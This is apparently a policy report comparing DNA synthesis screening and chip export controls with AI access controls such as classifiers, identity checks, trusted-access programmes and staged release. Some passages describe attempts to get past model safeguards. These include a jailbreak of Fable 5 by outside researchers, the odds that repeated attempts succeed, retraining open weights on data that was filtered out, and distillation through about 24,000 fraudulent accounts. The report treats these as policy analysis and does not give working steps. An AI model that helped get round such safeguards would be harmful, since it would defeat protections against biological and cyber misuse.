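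Another proposal is to control the riskiest training data, such as data linking a virus's genome to how severe a disease it causes. Vaccine developers need the same data, so Rivera recommends limited, tiered access modelled on All of Us, a US health research programme. To see its more detailed records, a user must:

- belong to an institution that takes contractual responsibility for its users;
- complete training and pass an examination;
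- agree to a code of conduct;
- describe each new project.

Users need approval only once, and they analyse the data on the programme's own cloud computers, which allows some oversight of what they do.

Developers can also leave hazardous data out of training. The makers of the protein model ESM3-open excluded proteins unique to viruses, among others. The model became much worse at predictions about viruses, but its general performance barely declined. However, someone with the weights can train a model further on the missing kind of data, so Rivera considers filtering effective only when the developer also controls access to the finished model.

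Many protein designers argue that a design is harmless until someone makes the molecule, so checks belong at DNA synthesis. Rivera agrees that screening there is essential but calls it one of the last checkpoints before someone could build a hazard. The two positions are compatible for now, since the case for relying on synthesis screening depends on providers doing it, and many may not.

### Before and after a release

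A developer can still check a great deal before publishing weights. It can filter the training data, test the finished model for dangerous capabilities and give outside experts early access. The tests should include versions without safeguards, because some recipients will remove the safeguards. The developer can also start with API access and publish the weights later if no serious problem appears, an approach called staged release.

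After a developer publishes a model's weights, it can release a corrected version but cannot make anyone switch to it. A hosting site can delete the file, but not the copies that people have already downloaded. Governments can warn users and restrict what their contractors run. Nobody can take the model away from a private user or see what that user does with it.

A mistake is therefore much more serious than it is for a DNA provider, which can ship one order wrongly and still refuse the next, because a developer that wrongly releases a model has approved every future user at once. Partial coverage also protects less. Strategic ambiguity offers no protection here, because developers announce their open models and often publish their test scores. If 19 of 20 developers hold back a dangerous capability and the last one releases it, an attacker will know where to find it. Testing by American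 developers alone would not have stopped Zhipu's release.

### Five questions, two kinds of weights

| Question | Closed weights | Open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Is the input hard to do without? | For the most advanced abilities, until an open model catches up | Rarely, because users can choose among similar models |
| Are the sellers few? | Yes, a handful of developers | Few developers make the best models, but anyone with a copy can pass it on |
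| Does the order show what it is for? | A contract with a partner may say | No |
| Can the seller identify the buyer? | Yes, unless the buyer is a thief | At most for the first download |
| Can anyone track or withdraw the goods afterwards? | While the developer or a trusted partner controls the machines | No |

A request for a biological design tool, such as one that designs proteins, reveals a little about what the user might want to do. It reveals less than a DNA order but more than a request for a general chatbot, which reveals almost nothing.

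## API access: checking users and requests

API access is the closest match in the AI supply chain to a DNA order. The developer sees the account and the whole request, much as a DNA provider sees the customer and the sequence. The developer can then refuse the request, keep a record of it or alert the authorities.

The main practical difference is speed. A DNA synthesis provider can hold a flagged order for days while staff ask for documents. People who use a chatbot expect an answer within seconds, so software has to make almost every decision. A refused user also finds out immediately and can try again with different wording.

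### One request from start to finish

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the company blocked almost all biology questions when it released Claude Fable 5 to the public in June 2026, because its tests had indicated that the model could significantly help someone trying to make a biological weapon. A virologist working on an influenza vaccine who asked for help with a viral protein would probably have been blocked too.

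Anthropic may already have checked the virologist's identity, because it asks for identification when customers want certain capabilities and during some routine checks. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, she would need a physical passport, driving licence or national identity card, and a phone in case she is asked for a live selfie. Someone verifying an organisation also gives its legal name, address and registration number. An outside company, Persona, collects and holds the images.

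Her request then passes through a classifier, a smaller AI system that looks for restricted subjects. Anthropic wrote rules on what to block and allow, produced examples from them and trained the classifier on those examples. The classifier flags virology, toxicology and molecular design as dual-use, meaning that the same work could help or harm people. Flagged requests go to Opus 5, a model with less biological ability, so the virologist gets an answer but probably a weaker one. A DNA provider would have asked her for evidence of legitimate use, whereas here she has to apply separately to a programme for vetted scientists.

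At OpenAI, the model may decline a request, or a separate system may block it, slow it down or send it to another model. The response can also depend on the user's history. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes how the company trained Astra, its most capable public model at the time, to refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users flagged as potentially high risk.

Anthropic keeps data from its Mythos models, the versions for vetted users, for 30 days by default to monitor safety (*Claude Mythos 5.2*). Suppliers on the new US government list will have to keep DNA screening records for at least eight years. An investigator who starts six months after an incident would therefore be more likely to find the DNA order than the conversation with the AI model.

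Many companies don't want an AI developer to keep any of their data. For them, Anthropic is introducing a system in which software checks requests stored on the customer's own cloud systems. By default, the customer's staff will do any human review, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*. This protects trade secrets and should work well against a rogue employee, but it offers less protection if the managers who choose the reviewers are misusing the model.

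A user who repeatedly breaks Anthropic's rules can lose the account and may appeal to its safeguards team.

### How often the classifiers are wrong

In August 2026 Anthropic retrained its biology classifier, which it had deliberately made overcautious, and reported about 85 per cent fewer switches to the weaker model. The change mostly benefits people asking about symptoms, laboratory results or school biology. Fable still does not answer professional questions about biology research and drug development.

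The safeguards on the next version, Fable 5.1, interrupt programmers' sessions over cybersecurity about 60 per cent less often. Some of that reduction comes from a more accurate classifier and some from a more permissive policy. Anthropic now lets the public model look for software vulnerabilities, but not write exploits, the programs that take advantage of them.

Anthropic did not publish a rate of missed dangerous requests with either update, so outsiders cannot tell whether the drop in false alarms came with more misses. It says only that the new biology classifier still generally catches harmful and dual-use research content. Some outside evidence exists for cybersecurity, where Anthropic commissioned two organisations to test Fable 5.1's safeguards. Anthropic reports no evidence of a critical jailbreak, meaning a way to make the model ignore its restrictions that is serious enough to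 get the top rating.

In June 2026, Amazon researchers reported a way past Fable 5's safeguards that let them use the model to find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic responded by training a better classifier, which blocks that technique more than 99 per cent of the time, according to ERP Today's *Anthropic's Ban Lift and Claude Science Launch Test the New Rules*.

Even stopping 99 per cent of attempts is less reassuring when a user can try repeatedly. If each attempt has an independent 1 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63 per cent. OpenAI accounts for this in one of its tests of Astra, where the model passes only if it resists every attempt in a series. Astra did better than earlier models, but the test did not include the classifiers that OpenAI adds in normal use.

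Closing accounts limits the number of attempts. If the developer suspends a user after five blocked attempts, the chance of success falls to about 5 per cent. But this works only if the user cannot open another account, so a content check depends partly on a good identity check.

### Trusted access in late 2026

A developer that blocks difficult questions for everyone also blocks the people who make vaccines and fix software. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore offer vetted customers the same models with fewer restrictions, along with some specialised models. For example, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are a single model with two sets of safeguards.

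| Programme | Who can apply | What approval unlocks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Fewer refusals on some models for defensive security work |
| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Organisations only | Specialised security models, and help with testing exploits on systems the user may lawfully test |
| OpenAI Trusted Access for Biology Research | Organisations | Use of OpenAI's main models for approved biology research |
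| OpenAI GPT-Rosalind | Organisations | A specialised life sciences model |
| Anthropic Cyber Verification Program | Security teams | Fewer restrictions on security work, including with Mythos models |
| Anthropic Life Sciences Verification Program | Life scientists | Fewer restrictions on biology, including with Mythos models |

An individual who wants Daybreak Blue must be at least 18, have a paid plan and own a physical security key, a small device used to confirm who is signing in. The key makes it harder to steal a vetted account and use its owner's permissions. The identity check includes government identification, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. OpenAI also forbids members to resell access or offer it to their own customers. Similarly, the gene synthesis consortium's protocol bars its members from selling regulated-pathogen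 sequences to resellers.

For biology, OpenAI mainly vets the institution. *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires a verifiable identity and affiliation, and a research purpose that fits the institution's mission. DNA providers accept similar proof of legitimacy. The applicant also declares that it has controls against misuse by insiders, with a named person in charge, and agrees to tell OpenAI within 24 hours of any suspected misuse. OpenAI can ask for documents at any time and suspend access without a refund. Unless it asks, it relies on the applicant's own word that the insider controls exist.

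Some legitimate users will fail these checks. OpenAI tells rejected individuals that its support staff cannot overrule a verification decision or explain the checks behind it. A technical error at OpenAI also removed access from some Daybreak Blue members, who had to apply again. In HHS's plum pox example, by contrast, the amateur biologist could discuss the flagged sequence with the provider and send more evidence.

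Both companies also release their strongest models in stages. In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 40 organisations access to Mythos Preview, while OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams to its security programme, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). Anthropic had reason to be cautious because a Mythos model wrote an exploit for a known Windows flaw in 31 minutes, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Anthropic later gave access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, then released Fable 5 to the public with tighter safeguards.

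OpenAI did something similar with Astra. Before the launch, *Path to Astra* promised to open advanced security work to a group of testers first, then to Daybreak Blue members. In November, Blue members still had only the standard version of Astra. The delay makes the staged access more credible, because OpenAI could have earned money by widening access sooner.

### Limits by country

Anthropic does not sell access in China or to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. OpenAI says Daybreak is unavailable in some regions because of its identity and eligibility requirements. GPT-Rosalind was available only to qualified American businesses in April 2026 and opened to eligible organisations worldwide on 11 September, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026). When Anthropic announced Mythos 5.1 that month, it was still available only to American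 organisations.

A government order showed how hard it is to apply such limits to individuals. On 12 June the Commerce Department directed Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. ERP Today reports that Anthropic could not reliably verify nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. According to Anthropic, the Amazon researchers' findings had prompted the government's concern. Anthropic later restored access to Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations with the government's approval.

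Anthropic had started asking some users for identification that spring, but this would not have solved the problem. It accepts driving licences, which usually do not prove nationality, and an American company may employ people from dozens of countries. The November 2026 rule on renting chips avoids this because it depends on where a customer's headquarters or ultimate parent is located. A data centre operator can check that before signing a contract, whereas a developer with millions of users would need to identify each person using its models.

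### Checking the scientist instead of the protein

*Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) argues that checking people works better than checking content for biological design tools. Software that compares a new protein with known dangerous ones can miss an unfamiliar design, and no software can reliably predict whether a protein will be harmful. But a developer can find out who the user is and whether a responsible institution will vouch for them.

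Like Egan and Heim's scheme for cloud companies, the proposal borrows from banking, where staff also investigate unusual patterns in a customer's transfers. It has three tiers:

1. **The institution vouches for the user.** A scientist applies through a university, company or other research body, which confirms the scientist's identity and purpose. The developer decides which institutions to trust and demands more of them for riskier tools. Anyone on a government sanctions list, or with a conviction under biological weapons laws, is ineligible.
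2. **Software screens the designs.** A match with a known pathogen leads to a review, and the reviewer considers what the user said the work was for. A vaccine researcher may have good reason to generate a protein like one from influenza. Someone who claimed to be studying mitochondria, the structures that supply cells with energy, would have to explain it.
3. **The developer watches behaviour over time.** Several minor warnings can add up to a review, but only a person can decide to suspend access.

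The case against content checks has weakened somewhat since the paper appeared in February 2026, because updated tools did well in Wittmann and colleagues' July tests on AI-designed variants. The case may strengthen again as design software improves, but the proposal keeps content checks as its second tier either way. It usefully adds the user's stated purpose, which helps a reviewer interpret an ambiguous match.

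The US government already delegates some vetting in this way. Under the Federal Select Agent Program, it sets the rules and runs security checks, while registered laboratories control daily access to dangerous pathogens. Developers could adopt the proposal through their terms of service, without waiting for a law. Feldman and colleagues also suggest agencies could make similar checks a condition of research grants, as the White House did for DNA synthesis.

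### Who would find it hard to get in

Independent researchers would need an institution to sponsor them. Feldman and colleagues see little reason for people outside institutions to use tools that could design a pandemic pathogen on their own. This argument is persuasive for the riskiest tools, but less so for the many that mainly help people study ordinary proteins. Feldman and colleagues would also treat an institution's refusal to sponsor someone as a possible sign of risk. But a university might refuse because it doesn't know the applicant or has no time to investigate, so a harmless researcher without contacts could look suspicious.

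The burden would also be heavier for poorer institutions. A developer might look for a biosafety committee, federal research funding or an existing relationship with the company, all of which favour large American universities. The proposal describes a one-time application as a small addition to a scientist's paperwork, but the institution would have to vet every applicant and answer for misuse. If it repeatedly vouched for the wrong people, all its scientists could lose access. A small college might reasonably decide not to take part. Similarly, OpenAI's early *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that standard safeguards can make work much harder for some researchers, but offers relief only to select institutions with service agreements.

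Checking users and requests also reduces privacy. When Anthropic introduced identity checks, some users worried about what would happen to their documents, according to TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access certain capabilities*. Anthropic promises not to train models on the data or share it for marketing. The third tier would collect more sensitive data than a passport photograph, because a record of a scientist's designs over several months could reveal an unpublished discovery or a company's next drug.

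The most serious problem is how to correct wrongful bans. Feldman and colleagues want developers to share lists of people and institutions that have lost access, so that a banned user cannot move to a competitor. This would make bans much more effective, but it would also do much more damage to anyone banned by mistake. They leave appeals to each developer, although a shared list needs a common process for correcting errors.

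They also acknowledge that a government could set up a false research institute and that a genuine scientist could misuse a tool slowly enough to avoid attention. Their approach works only for tools whose weights stay private.

### One credential for DNA and AI

A scientist who orders DNA from three companies may have to pass a legitimacy check at each one, and another with an AI developer. The IFP essay proposes a central credential that the scientist could earn once and use with both DNA providers and AI platforms. Sentinel Bio, whose staff wrote the essay, is supporting a project to build one.

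DNA providers could save substantially, because checking customers costs them far more than checking sequences. A small provider could accept the credential instead of hiring its own reviewers. IFP adds that a shared system could reveal suspicious activity that no single company would notice. For example, it might show that someone had designed a protein on one platform and then ordered its gene in pieces from four providers.

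To detect patterns, the system would need to keep records of what people design and order, not just who they are. Those records would attract thieves, and DNA customers already expect providers to keep their designs confidential. A simpler credential that confirmed only identity and affiliation would be safer to run but would not detect patterns.

A credential also cannot show whether a particular request is legitimate. A scientist with a good reason to study influenza may have no good reason to order smallpox DNA, so companies would still need to compare each sensitive order with the holder's stated work. The credential would remove the repeated paperwork, which probably justifies it as long as scientists without one could still use the older route.

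### The 24,000 accounts

Distillation has tested account checks on a large scale. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Anthropic's models, which they could use to train their own. It attributes over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

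Distillation is a legitimate technique that developers often use to make cheaper versions of their own models. Anthropic accuses these companies of breaking its terms of service and its ban on commercial use in China. It says it identified them with high confidence from internet addresses, account data and, in some cases, information from other companies. Outsiders cannot check most of this evidence, and Anthropic competes with these companies. But it had direct access to the traffic, so its count of accounts and exchanges is probably more reliable than its identification of who was behind them.

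The accounts averaged only about 670 exchanges each, which a busy programmer could reach in a few weeks. Individual requests often looked ordinary too. Anthropic recognised the campaigns from patterns across accounts, such as shared payment methods, coordinated timing and thousands of similar requests aimed at the same ability. Commercial resellers ran many of the accounts and replaced those that Anthropic closed. One network controlled more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the campaigns' requests with those of unrelated customers.

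Anthropic responded by improving detection and tightening checks on the account types that resellers had exploited most, including education, security research and start-up accounts. It also began sharing technical evidence with other developers, cloud companies and the authorities. In September 2026 it changed its API to stop one publicly documented distillation technique, at first only for new accounts. OpenAI requires organisations to verify their identity before using its latest models through the API, and Forrester's *OpenAI Requires Identity Verification For Access To Its Latest Models* predicts that this will tie each developer to a single organisation. That would make large networks of accounts more expensive to run.

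The June order, the US government's clearest intervention in foreign access that year, concerned Fable 5's safeguards rather than distillation. Anthropic argues that distillation strengthens the case for chip controls because training on millions of answers still takes chips. This is true, but distillation also lets a company short of chips make up part of the shortfall by buying answers.

### The same obstacles as DNA

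DNA providers disagree about many sequences, but they can start from government lists of regulated pathogens. A list of dangerous requests would be much harder to write because people can ask the same question in many ways, so each developer sets its own limits. In late 2026, anyone could use Fable 5.1 to look for software vulnerabilities, while OpenAI reserved advanced vulnerability research for Daybreak Red. A shared set of test questions would let outsiders compare developers, though developers would have to keep the questions secret so that nobody could train a model to pass.

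In both fields, a customer can split a harmful request into parts that each look harmless. An AI developer can see a user's whole history on its own service, which is an advantage over a DNA provider that receives a single order, but neither can see what the customer requests elsewhere. IFP says work has begun on a clearing house where DNA companies could detect orders split between them. Anthropic's exchange of evidence with other developers serves a similar purpose for distillation, but participation is voluntary.

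Competition also weakens both kinds of check. A scientist whose requests Anthropic keeps sending to a weaker model may switch to another developer, just as a laboratory may leave a slow DNA provider. Feldman and colleagues recognise that developers may hesitate to ban a customer who can immediately go to a rival. AI developers also have to worry that the customer can switch to an open-weight model with no account checks.

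### The five questions put to an API

Users don't need any particular API for most work, since several companies sell similar models. The most advanced capabilities are harder to replace, so checking users and requests matters most in the months before an open model matches them. Far fewer companies sell models at that level than make gene-length DNA, although resellers give people more places to get access.

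A request reveals more about the user's purpose than an order for chips or cloud computing does. It can be less informative than a DNA sequence, because the user chooses how to describe the work and can leave out the part that would cause concern. But a developer often sees a long conversation, in which the purpose may become clear.

By asking for documents and verifying the institution, developers can identify a buyer as reliably as a DNA provider can. They do this for trusted-access programmes, but an ordinary account still requires much less, as the distillation campaigns showed.

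A developer can withdraw a user's access within seconds, but it can't take back the answers its model has already given. Losing the account could end a project that needs months of help. It makes little difference to someone who already has the one answer they needed, or to a company that has collected enough answers to train its own model.

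## Whether countries can be brought to the same rules

A buyer refused by sellers in one country can try sellers in another. The United States can regulate its own companies and attach conditions to its exports and research grants, but it needs other governments to cover the rest of the market for either synthetic DNA or chips. Several governments want DNA sellers to screen but have been slow to require it. The United States has moved quickly on chips, despite China's opposition and with uneven help from other governments.

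### DNA rules outside the United States

| Jurisdiction | Form | What it asks of DNA sellers | Stage in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Proposed regulation | Mandatory screening, with fines of up to 5 per cent of worldwide annual revenue | In negotiation, with adoption expected in 2027 |
| United Kingdom | Guidance | Voluntary screening of sequences and customers | In use since October 2024, while ministers consider a law |
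| New Zealand | Bill | Mandatory screening, with regulators to settle the details | Stalled |
| China | No screening rule | Nothing specific | Some large companies screen voluntarily |

The EU's proposed Biotech Act would cover every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA or RNA in the Union, whoever funds the research. Sellers would have to screen orders and report suspicious ones, and benchtop synthesizers would need built-in screening. National authorities would audit sellers according to risk, as Mehta and Hopkins explain. A company with revenue of €100 million could be fined up to €5 million, whereas penalties under the US policy fall mainly on the scientists who buy. The European Commission also argues for a common law on the grounds that differing national rules raise companies' costs.

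Screening is a small part of the Act. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) describes a package meant mainly to make European health biotechnology more competitive through simpler procedures and easier access to finance. The Commission proposed the package in December 2025. Six months later, health ministers agreed their position on a companion directive about genetically modified micro-organisms but held only a first debate on the regulation that contains the screening rules, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council adopts position on European biotech directive*.

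Britain does not require DNA synthesis screening. The UK government's *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers* applies to everyone who sells or uses synthetic nucleic acids in the country, but nobody enforces it. IFP says the government made mandatory screening a priority in 2025. In August 2026, The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* reported that ministers were still deciding whether to write new biological weapons legislation or amend existing laws.

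New Zealand's Gene Technology Bill would require regulators to approve and oversee DNA providers and make it an offence for providers to break the rules. The bill would also change the rules on genetic modification, and it had stalled over those changes by October 2026, when Mehta and Hopkins published their survey. A screening rule inside a larger package can pass without much attention, but it also faces opposition aimed at the rest of the package. The EU's proposal carries the same risk.

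China has no national screening requirement. According to the newsletter ChinaTalk, article 63 of its Biosecurity Law requires government departments to monitor people who obtain or transfer organisms and toxins usable in biological weapons. Officials could treat this as a basis for screening, but the article does not mention checking DNA orders. Some leading companies screen anyway. BGI joined the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC) in 2017, and GenScript and Tsingke are also members. *Governance of Dual-Use Risks of Synthetic Biology* (Zhang, 2025) describes a biosafety research centre at Tianjin University that works on screening tools, domestic policy and international collaboration.

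China's choice matters because it has about a third of the companies that make gene-length DNA. If the United States and the EU made all their companies screen, 69 per cent of companies elsewhere would still have to screen to reach Sentinel Bio's target of 80 per cent of companies worldwide. If China also made all its companies screen, only about 35 per cent of companies in the remaining countries would have to.

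### Three routes to common practice

Companies in different countries can follow the same technical standard before their governments agree on a law. In 2024 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published ISO 20688-2, which Zakaria and colleagues call the first globally negotiated standard for screening synthetic DNA orders. It covers gene fragments, genes and genomes. A separate part of the series deals with the production and quality of pieces up to about 250 bases, so the screening provisions do not cover many of the short pieces that worry Sentinel Bio. Countries do not have to adopt the standard, but a regulator or a university's purchasing department can cite it instead of writing its own requirements.

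A screening standard is of little use to a company without screening software. IBBIS offers a free, open screening tool called the Common Mechanism, which it developed with experts from Africa, Asia, Europe and North America. IBBIS is based in Switzerland so that companies will not see the tool as belonging to one government. A shared tool also helps because companies compile their own lists of dangerous sequences, and a customer whom one company refuses may find another whose list has a gap.

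Free software has not been enough to make screening normal. *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* concluded that companies need further incentives to adopt and improve screening, particularly outside the United States. Researchers in 15 African countries told IBBIS in interviews that the providers they used did little or no screening, which they blamed on the lack of clear regulation. Zakaria and colleagues think many governments have never considered the subject, and suggest starting with basic sequence matching and a short customer checklist. They argue that small providers elsewhere may never start screening if wealthy countries insist from the start on defences against AI-designed sequences. This seems right for companies that now do no screening, though a basic check would not satisfy the new US policy.

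IGSC members in the United States, Europe and China have accepted the same protocol without a treaty. But the consortium relies on members' dues and voluntary cooperation, and has no power to audit or punish them. Membership is also weak evidence of good screening. In the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's 2023 test, 12 of the 13 IGSC members that received an order shipped it, according to Zakaria and colleagues, though companies then had no agreed standard for what to refuse.

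The third route is market access. American customers buy 30 to 40 per cent of the world's synthetic DNA, so a foreign company has a reason to meet American conditions. The German provider in IFP's essay adopted a better screening tool to keep customers who wanted to qualify for US research grants, although no German law required it. Under self-attestation, the provider could have posted a statement and changed little. If it uses the tool on every order, customers with no connection to the United States go through the same check.

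It is only one example, and evidence from China is less encouraging. Hovde and colleagues found that just one Chinese gene synthesis company had attested to the 2024 framework. Access to the American market is the strongest incentive for companies that already sell to American scientists or hope to, and those are probably the more careful ones. A small company with only local customers loses nothing by ignoring the framework.

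Mehta and Hopkins estimate that binding US rules could reduce the risk from roughly half of global orders, because foreign companies would have to comply to enter the market. A company might still run two systems and screen only its American orders. Mehta and Hopkins also want trade agreements in which countries recognise each other's screening certificates, so that a provider would not need a separate one for each market. Nearly all independent screening services are American, and the two propose tax incentives and export finance to help them sell abroad, which may put other governments off.

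### Allies and the chip controls

American chip controls depend on cooperation from foreign companies and allied governments. The United States can require the companies to cooperate because it applies its export rules to many chips that foreign factories make with American technology. TSMC therefore has to follow those rules in Taiwan, regardless of Taiwanese law. Allied governments have to act because China could make more advanced chips of its own if it could buy the best manufacturing equipment, much of which comes from the Netherlands and Japan. Both countries introduced export licensing for some of that equipment in 2023, after negotiations with the United States.

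The Dutch and Japanese governments have their own security concerns about China, but their equipment makers lose sales there. Malaysia has less reason to want the controls. It has attracted nearly $100 billion of data centre investment since 2021, some of which depends on Chinese customers. In 2025 it imposed its own controls on the movement of US-made AI chips after pressure from Washington, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026).

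The November 2026 rule increased the pressure. The Bureau of Industry and Security says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and consider several consequences for them:

- import restrictions;
- new licence requirements for advanced chips;
- a lower status in the US export-control system;
- trade blacklisting and temporary export bans for the foreign companies and people involved.

Malaysia's position changed within days. On 12 November, four days before the rule came out, trade minister Johari Abdul Ghani said he had no plans to investigate Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian unit, and could not see which law would apply if it used the chips in its own data centres. He was also considering a law that would let the government monitor data centres and their chips. By 19 November, Malaysia was investigating Speedmatrix (AsiaOne, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI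 chip rules*, 2026), and Johari had said that data centres should comply with the American rules. Megaspeed denies the allegations. Also on 19 November, a deputy minister told parliament that Malaysia would review chip shipments for illegal re-exports (Alhadjri and Zain, *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*, 2026). The government was soon preparing to warn data centres about companies on US blacklists (Tan, *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*, 2026).

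The threat of consequences probably contributed to this change, but Malaysia was also under market pressure. Bankers said they had halted about half of all financing deals for planned Malaysian data centres even before the rule appeared (Teoh, 2026, *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling*). Johari has also asked Washington for evidence, including shipping documents, before he accuses anyone of re-exporting chips. BIS will therefore have to distinguish governments that tolerate evasion from those that lack the information to stop it. If BIS keeps its intelligence secret, it may punish governments that lack that information.

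Singapore responded more cautiously. Its ministries said they "do not condone" companies that use a connection with Singapore to break other countries' export controls, and that they would act against anyone who broke Singapore's own laws, but they did not promise to enforce American law (AsiaOne's *US chip export control* (2026)). They are discussing "trusted access" for Singaporean companies with US officials, which suggests that they would rather seek an exemption than contest the controls.

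In Thailand, The Nation's *US AI chip rules for 5 countries due Nov 19* (2026) reported that the exemption for American companies could put other data centre operators at a disadvantage. In Brazil, The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026) complained that the rule gave no reason for listing the country. Without a reason, Brazil's government cannot know what would get the country removed.

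China's foreign ministry called the rule economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction", meaning one country applying its law inside others (蔺, *US chip export restrictions 'typical economic coercion'*, 2026). The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures but also asked for consultation, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

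### Shared danger and rivalry

A pandemic that began with a DNA order placed with a Chinese company could kill people in Chicago, and vice versa, so every government benefits when other countries' sellers screen their orders. Screening is most likely to stop individuals and small groups, whom almost any government would want to stop.

Governments also give up no military option by accepting screening, because a state that wanted a biological weapon could make its own DNA. That makes screening easier for a suspicious government to accept. It also means screening would do very little about state programmes, which is a serious limit on the protection it offers. According to Mehta and Hopkins, US intelligence assessments have listed biological weapons threats from Russia, China, Iran and North Korea every year since 2022.

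Chip controls succeed to the extent that they leave China with less computing power. BIS says it wants to undermine Chinese companies' ability to train advanced models, so the Chinese government is unlikely to help enforce the controls. Chinese police have no reason to pursue dealers in smuggled NVIDIA chips, because selling the chips is legal in China, but they would have good reason to pursue someone in Shanghai who tried to buy smallpox DNA.

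Countries such as Malaysia lose some investment and take on extra paperwork because of the chip controls, while the main benefit goes to the United States. They cooperate mostly because they want to keep buying American chips. If Chinese chips became good enough to replace them, the threat of losing access would matter less. A DNA screening rule also imposes burdens, but it protects the country that adopts it.

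Shared interest has not produced faster rules, however. BIS announced its chip rule on a Monday and put it into force that Thursday, while the EU expects to take more than a year to adopt its DNA law. A powerful government backs chip controls and treats them as urgent. DNA screening has few determined opponents, but most governments give it low priority, and each can hope to benefit from other countries' screening without paying for its own.

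### The fear of losing business to China

If countries share the danger but whoever acts first bears the cost, American companies might lose customers to Chinese companies that don't screen. DNA screening would then involve some of the same rivalry as the chip trade.

ChinaTalk gives three reasons to doubt this. Ordering DNA takes days, whereas developing a drug takes years, so a short delay at the start rarely matters. Customer checks are getting cheaper. The newsletter adds that companies with 80 per cent of global capacity already screen voluntarily, which they would be unlikely to do if screening drove away many customers. The 80 per cent figure comes from the industry and is unverified, and large companies may be better able to absorb the cost of screening than small ones.

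*Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*, an opinion article in the *Washington Examiner*, points out that a rule covering all sales to American customers would also bind Chinese sellers, so they could not skip screening to undercut American companies in the world's largest market. They could still do so in India or Brazil. Companies that compete mainly on price and delivery speed would benefit most, and some American exporters might lose orders.

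The gap is probably small. By Zhang's figures, the Chinese DNA synthesis market was worth 0.9 billion yuan in 2023, about an eighth of the world total of 7.16 billion, although China has a third of the companies that make gene-length DNA. Many of those companies are presumably small or sell other things too. Worry about competition is therefore a poor reason to wait for China, though it is a reason to apply the law to imports and press for similar rules abroad.

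### Could Washington and Beijing cooperate?

ChinaTalk distinguishes two kinds of cooperation. Contingent cooperation works only if both sides act, as in an arms treaty, where a country that disarms alone becomes weaker than one that cheats. In demonstrated cooperation, each country does what it wants to do anyway and shows the other that it has done so. DNA screening is the second kind, because an American law would protect Americans even if China did nothing, and would protect them better if China acted too.

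The newsletter suggests that the two governments begin by agreeing which sequences, order lengths and customer details a basic check should cover. Each government would then require its companies to screen orders, and would publish the results. The governments would have to decide what to count. The share of orders screened is more informative, but companies are reluctant to disclose their orders. The share of companies that have passed an outside test is easier to report, but it can be distorted if many of the companies are tiny.

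China may have more to gain from screening than the United States. According to ChinaTalk, its leading AI models perform comparably to Western ones in tests of potentially dangerous biology but have less effective safeguards. Many are also open-weight. Screening DNA orders would catch some of the misuse that these models fail to block.

The United States and China have a channel for such talks. Christine Wormuth of NTI wrote that, after a 2026 summit between Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would start talking about AI safety, including misuse by terrorists. She wants biosecurity high on the agenda. In October, China's commerce ministry attacked an American order that told civilian federal agencies to stop using Chinese AI, but in the same statement it urged Washington to make good use of the two countries' AI dialogue (Xinhua's *China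 firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026)). The chip dispute has not ended the talks, though it does not help them. The Commerce Department issued the November rule just as Trump set off to meet Xi, according to The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026).

Publishing totals is easier than exchanging information about customers, which the companies or their governments would have to do to detect an order split between an American and a Chinese company. Mehta and Hopkins warn that mistrust already discourages such exchanges. ChinaTalk suggests leaving them for later and letting each country deal with its own suspicious buyers. It also suggests keeping the talks out of the Biological Weapons Convention, where old disputes about inspections could slow them down. Starting with the two countries is sensible, but it leaves out the many countries whose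 companies screen least.

Until someone outside the two governments tests the sellers, published totals would be each government's unverified account of its own screening. That matters less than it would in an arms treaty, because a country that exaggerates its screening remains exposed to its own careless sellers. But the exaggeration would still mislead other countries about how well protected they are.

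### AI checks that rivals could share

Governments can adopt the same check on AI more easily when they want to stop the same people. Among AI checks, user checks for dangerous biology are the most similar to DNA screening. China and the United States could each require AI developers to verify a scientist's institution before a model helps with work on dangerous pathogens. The two countries would only need to agree on minimum rules, such as which subjects require a check and how well a model must perform on a secret set of test questions, and neither would have to give the other a list of users. The DNA standard and the Common Mechanism show that specialists from many countries can agree on such technical details.

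User checks do not cover people who have downloaded an open-weight model, so a shared rule would also have to require testing before release. This would be a heavier burden for China, whose developers win foreign users by publishing their weights. But a developer could leave hazardous data on viruses out of training and still publish a model that writes software just as well. An agreement limited to the most dangerous biological abilities would therefore hurt Chinese developers much less than a general limit on open models.

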